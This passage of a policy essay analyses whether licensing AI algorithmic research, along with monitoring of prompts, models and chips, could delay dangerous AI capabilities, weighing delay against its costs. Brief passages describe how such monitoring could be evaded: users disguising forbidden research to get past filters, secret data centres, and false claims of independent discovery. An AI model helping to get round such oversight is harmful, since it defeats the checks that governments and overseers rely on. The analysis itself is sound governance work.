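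A simpler objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a very profitable breakthrough for years, though he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. The objection still weakens his case. Large laboratories have had as much computing power as sixteen H100s for at least eight years. If the chance of somebody finding the algorithm had been 50% each year, the chance that nobody found it in eight years would be less than one in 250. So either the algorithm does not exist in the form Byrnes imagines, or the discovery rate is low enough that licensing could delay the discovery for a long time.

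Suppose the average wait is 15 years, the middle of his range, and researchers don't duplicate one another's work. A licence that left 46% of the research effort in place would extend the wait to 33 years. But the right people would be hard to reach, because they might be neuroscientists or academics with a few chips, and their work might look harmless until shortly before it succeeded. If the licence stopped only a tenth of them, the wait would be less than 17 years. Limits on experiments would barely delay this kind of algorithm, and the delay would depend on how many of these scattered researchers the licence stopped.

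### AI systems that do research

So far people have done the searching, but companies increasingly give research tasks to AI agents, models that can write code, run it and act on the results. Byrnes expected language models to remain useful tools, much like programming software, rather than become researchers themselves, but the results of 2026 make this prediction look less likely.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the time at complex code for running finished models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that even when agents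 succeeded at longer tasks, of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time.

These figures cover short tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate. Deciding what to try is a large part of discovery, so the figures don't show that an agent could have thought of the transformer. But agents that do only the routine work could still undo part of a licence's effect by helping the remaining researchers get more done.

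*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by the middle of August, OpenAI was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, each researcher would be doing the work of about four people. A licence that left 5% of researchers, but let them keep their agents, would then leave 20% as much effort as the whole field had before agents. If no work were duplicated, an idea that the field would have found in six months before agents would take the remaining researchers about two and a half years, rather than the ten it would take them without agents. An agent's day is probably worth much less than a person's, so this estimate overstates the effect now but could understate it within a few years.

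Agents still need chips for their experiments. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has reached a record, but Jungco notes that the company's computing power also grew substantially, so nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to agents. An agent that monitors a training run saves a person's time, but the run still needs just as much computing power. Scher notes that no public evidence settles how much a shortage of computing power slows research at the leading companies. If that shortage is the main constraint, adding agents will speed up discovery only a little, and controls on chips will become more important than controls on people.

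Mathematics gives an idea of what happens when research needs no experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and it solved or made progress on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each success. A small, secret group could afford that. However, a computer can check a finished proof quickly, while testing an idea for training AI may require a large model. AI agents will probably speed up algorithmic research most where ideas are as easy to check as proofs. The nine almost cost-free innovations in Barnett's catalogue are good candidates, and so is anything that runs on a single graphics card.

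### Many copies of a few models

AI researchers could also change how often people make the same discovery. In July 2026, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California produced separate proofs for the same cryptography problem. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that both groups had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways. The proofs would count as a multiple by the usual definition, but the two efforts were less independent than two people working alone because the same model helped with both. Clear cases of different companies' AI systems independently making the same discovery are harder to find.

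Copies of one model have learned from the same text and tend to have the same habits. Suppose that a hundred researchers each have a 5% chance of trying the approach that works. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is 99%. Now suppose that the hundred are 25 copies each of four AI models, and that copies of the same model always make the same choice. The chance falls to 19%, because the hundred researchers make only four independent choices. But when one model chooses the right approach, its 25 copies find the idea at about the same time.

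Real copies differ more than this, because companies build some randomness into a model's answers and users ask for different things. Still, the example shows how AI could make multiples more common without making discovery much more certain. Almost everyone who used a new model would come up with some of the same ideas within weeks of its release, but other ideas would occur to nobody until a different model came along.

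A licence that applied only to people would do little to delay ideas of the first kind. If a thousand research groups can get the same idea by asking the same model, stopping 950 of them delays it very little, because its timing depends on when the model is released. Withholding that model could delay the idea for all thousand groups, more easily than any rule for individual researchers could. The number of different models would matter more than the number of copies, so a government would delay the idea more by stopping the last few independent developers than by rationing each customer's use.

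It may also become harder to tell who discovered something independently. The Week's *Proof* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have accused OpenAI of taking their unpublished work for a result that it credited to AI. Whether or not they are right, outsiders can't easily check what a model's training data or prompts contained. A company accused of using a restricted idea could say that its model had produced the idea independently, and a regulator would need detailed records of the model's training and use to check this.

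### Extending a licence to models and chips

A secret project currently needs skilled people and computers. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research, it will need only computers and a copy of a capable model. The previous case for licensing depended largely on how few people have the right skills and how many of them would obey the law, but neither fact would help much against a project that could copy its AI researchers.

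Scher therefore includes AI models and chips among the things that inspectors might monitor. Software could scan prompts and model outputs for signs of restricted research, as AI companies already do for other forbidden uses. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs at large sites and look for undeclared methods. A hidden group might discover an algorithm using its own chips, but it would risk exposure by trying to use it on a monitored cluster. People would probably object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

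Users could try to disguise forbidden research as something harmless, much as they already get round other filters. A stricter rule would allow chips to run only approved models, but it is hard to show that a model can't do AI research, because showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. The closest precedent for this rule is copy-protection software for films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

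Governments could try to prevent companies from training models that are capable of AI research. Scher suggests, for example, that they might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. These rules would also make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their main commercial uses, and would not affect models that companies had already trained.

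Training data would need rules too, because models can write it. Like Patel and Han, Millidge attributes much algorithmic progress to better data (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025), though he argues from experience rather than experiments. If they are right, someone could improve a new model by having an approved model write its training data, without discovering any algorithm. Scher mentions limiting how much AI-written text developers may use and which models may write it, but he expects improvements in data to be hard to detect.

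None of these checks works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since a project could use them to run both its experiments and the AI that designs them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a small enough model could run on a home computer. If open-weight models stay some months behind the best closed ones, a government that wants to keep AIs that can do research out of unlicensed hands will have only months to act after the first good one appears. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the government cannot recall their copies.

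## What a delay buys and what it costs

A licence that can't prevent a discovery may still postpone it for long enough to be useful. Suppose that a dangerous AI ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that governments prohibit training runs above 10^24, as Scher and colleagues propose. Nobody can then produce the ability within the limit until algorithms become a hundred times more efficient. If they improve threefold each year, this takes

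log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The limit on training alone produces the 4.2-year delay. A research licence lengthens the delay by slowing algorithmic progress to q^λ times its previous rate, where q is the share of research effort that remains and λ measures how strongly progress depends on effort.

| Research effort remaining | Years if λ = 0.5 | Years if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
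| 46% | 6 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 84 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Under the strict licence, λ is the least certain input. If it were 0.2, the average in studies of the wider economy, the 19 years would fall below eight. Under the weaker licence, the starting rate matters more. Across the interval Ho and colleagues gave for it, the six years could be anything from four to eleven.

Progress may also be faster now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If algorithmic progress had doubled in speed everywhere, every figure in the table would halve. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous ability takes. If it took 10^27 FLOP, every figure would grow by half. New methods also tend to bring smaller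 gains in smaller training runs, so progress could slow as the computing needed approaches the limit.

Under the strict licence with λ at 0.5, a single discovery that brought a jump as large as the one Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer would cut the 19-year delay by eight years. The licence makes such a discovery less likely in any given year, but a government couldn't count on the full 19 years.

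### What the time is for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers today's models far more informative to study. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had even an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) before models reached critical levels of ability.

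By this reasoning, a delay is most valuable when researchers already have something close to the dangerous system to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) similarly favours, under many assumptions, moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. A research licence imposes a delay earlier, before anyone has found the idea.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for not waiting to impose restrictions. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a model can do AI research, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. These are good reasons to have restrictions ready, but they don't make a year of delay early on as useful as a year of delay later.

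A delay would also allow time for work other than safety research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2040 plan, wants society to have more time to prepare, and his colleague Thomas Larsen wants superintelligence to be developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, wants American laboratories to improve their security, since a rival could otherwise steal their lead overnight. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would have companies report how they use their computers and let auditors check the reports. Later limits on research would be hard to enforce without such checks, so a short delay to set them up might help make a longer one possible.

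Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt they propose, including several years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. A government without such a list would have trouble telling whether it was using the time well.

If nobody does any of this, the ability will be about as dangerous when it arrives as it would have been earlier. A licence can also waste the extra time by slowing safety research too. With 46% of the effort left and λ at 0.5, algorithmic progress runs at 68% of its former speed. If safety research also runs at 68%, six years under the licence will produce only as much of it as 4.2 years would have without one. At 60%, they will produce less. More safety research gets done before the ability arrives only if the licence slows that research less than it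 slows algorithmic progress.

Bostrom finds that the best length of delay depends on how quickly safety improves. When it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and when it barely improves, there is usually little point in delaying. The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a rate between these extremes.

A government might also get more safety research without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, delayed no capability and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. Of the plans Gan tested, the best one that also cut capabilities research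 lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is a serious argument against using delay as the main tool, but Gan limited how long any capability could be held back, so the model can't show what a licence lasting decades would achieve.

### Waiting periods and a six-week pause

Most of the proposals that companies and forecasters made in late 2026 would delay AI development by months, not decades. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping or pausing AI but wants American law to slow it. He suggests a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would work like a research licence for AI models instead of human researchers. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

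The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2040 plan, has estimated the effects of these steps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of only two or three days for the six-week delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The largest effect is from the limit on computing in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would allow companies to spend only 15% of their computing power on improving capabilities from January 2027.

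| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
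| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

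The 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies again to each new model. But the company loses less than 60 days each time, because its researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and supposes that six more generations of models remain once rapid self-improvement begins. Even if Anthropic lost the full 14 days each time, the total delay would be only 84 days. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

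A pause by one developer achieves very little, partly because the developer seldom stops all its work. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms while the training run waits, and the delayed model can then use the improvements. Rivals can also keep working. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage about the delay, in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

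With λ at 0.5, even if a company with a quarter of the world's research effort stopped all research for six weeks, progress would continue at 87% of its usual speed and the field would lose less than six days. A licence that applied to every developer could do far more, because none of them could use the time to overtake the others.

### What people lose by waiting

Even a licence that worked perfectly would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most such deaths.

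Bostrom assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence removes the risks of ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

He then allows for safety to improve over time. A person with an average of 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the chance of a safe launch is 80%, waiting another year helps that person only if it raises the chance to about 82%. Safety researchers might manage that for a few years, but probably not for decades.

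Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Future generations have much more to lose from extinction than from a few years' delay. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, and the chance of that is probably well below 2.5% a year. Not all living people agree that speed is in their interest, either. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent and worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65.

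A licence would leave some of the benefits of AI in place. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, people would keep existing models and specialised systems but lose whatever more general systems could have added. In medicine, that loss might still be large if Amodei is right about what general AI can do.

Licensing could also hold back safety research that depends on stronger models. AI companies hope to have AI do much of this research, and they would have to wait longer for models capable of it. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such models might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that developers might not be able to trust these models. Researchers can also still learn plenty from existing models, as Amodei's own argument implies.

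Writing a licence that spares safety research is harder. Larsen and Dean would count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. A licence with the same definition would restrict some useful safety work. But if a licence exempted everything with a safety benefit, companies could describe a lot of restricted research as safety research.

### Rivals and hidden work

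Licensing in only some countries gives the others time to catch up. Parrack replies that America's lead in research is only a few months anyway, and that its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one and could do research about 1.9 times as fast, equivalent to a λ of about 0.5. The American laboratory could therefore give up much of its research computing and still keep pace. He also thinks a slower pace might add little delay overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

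This reply works well for a limit on the computing power that companies use for research, but less well for a research licence, because American companies could not use their extra chips to look for algorithms if the law prohibited the search. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that licensing at home would slow foreign rivals somewhat, since they would have worse American algorithms to steal and weaker models to copy. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

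Another drawback is that research may move to places where nobody can see it. Barnett thinks strict limits on computing could encourage researchers to look for methods that need less of it. Inspectors would find those methods the hardest to detect. A company that would once have reported a dangerous result might also keep quiet, because the report would show that it had broken the law.

Supporters of licensing can answer that hidden groups would progress more slowly. Protecting people who report violations would make hiring riskier for these groups. A government could also promise not to punish researchers who make a discovery by accident and promptly report it. That promise would have to be believable and in place from the start, or the first people to make such discoveries would have a strong reason to hide them.

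### Computing power that piles up

Chip makers keep improving their products while an algorithm is delayed. If computing keeps getting cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the same money will buy about five times as much after six years, and well over a hundred times as much after 19. Somebody who found the algorithm after such a delay could immediately run it on far more computing power than anyone could have afforded at the start. People would have less time to notice problems and adapt than if the algorithm had arrived early and developers had scaled it up gradually.

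Limits on training would make it illegal for the finder to use all those chips, but the chips would still be there if the limits failed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke their agreement might therefore be able to move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent misuse.

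Licensing algorithmic research without limiting chips or training could make the eventual discovery more sudden than it would have been otherwise. The delay might still be worth having if the time led to much better safety methods.

### When a certain discovery is worth delaying

Suppose somebody is sure to find a dangerous algorithm, and finding it today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Licensing delays the discovery by two years, and safety research in that time cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, to 16.2%. Future generations clearly gain from this, provided the risk from other disasters is small. For people alive now, the delay makes almost no difference. On Bostrom's figures, about 5% of them die during the wait, so their chance of living to see a safe outcome falls from 80% to 79.7%.

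If safety research instead cuts the risk by a fifth each year, their chance rises to 83%, and the delay is worthwhile for both groups. If nobody uses the time, their chance falls to 76%. In each case the licence delays the discovery by two years but doesn't prevent it.

A mild licence is hard to justify if effort makes little difference to progress. With λ at 0.2, cutting research effort to 46% would add only about eight months to the 4.2 years in the first example, and the government would have to monitor tens of thousands of researchers. Those months could still be valuable if a safety test or an international inspection system were nearly ready.

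A licensing rule can do harm even when it delays a discovery by years. Suppose law-abiding companies would find the algorithm in four years, and a less careful group beyond the law's reach would find it in six. If the rule stops only the companies, the world gains two years, but the less careful group finds the algorithm first. If the risk of catastrophe would have been 10% with the companies and 30% with the group, two years of safety research would have to cut the group's risk by two-thirds to bring it back to 10%. The group might also ignore the research. Before refusing licences to the most careful developers, a government would need good evidence that it could stop the others too.

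How a licence ends also matters. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned the agreement, several countries could start racing at once, with years' worth of new chips available.
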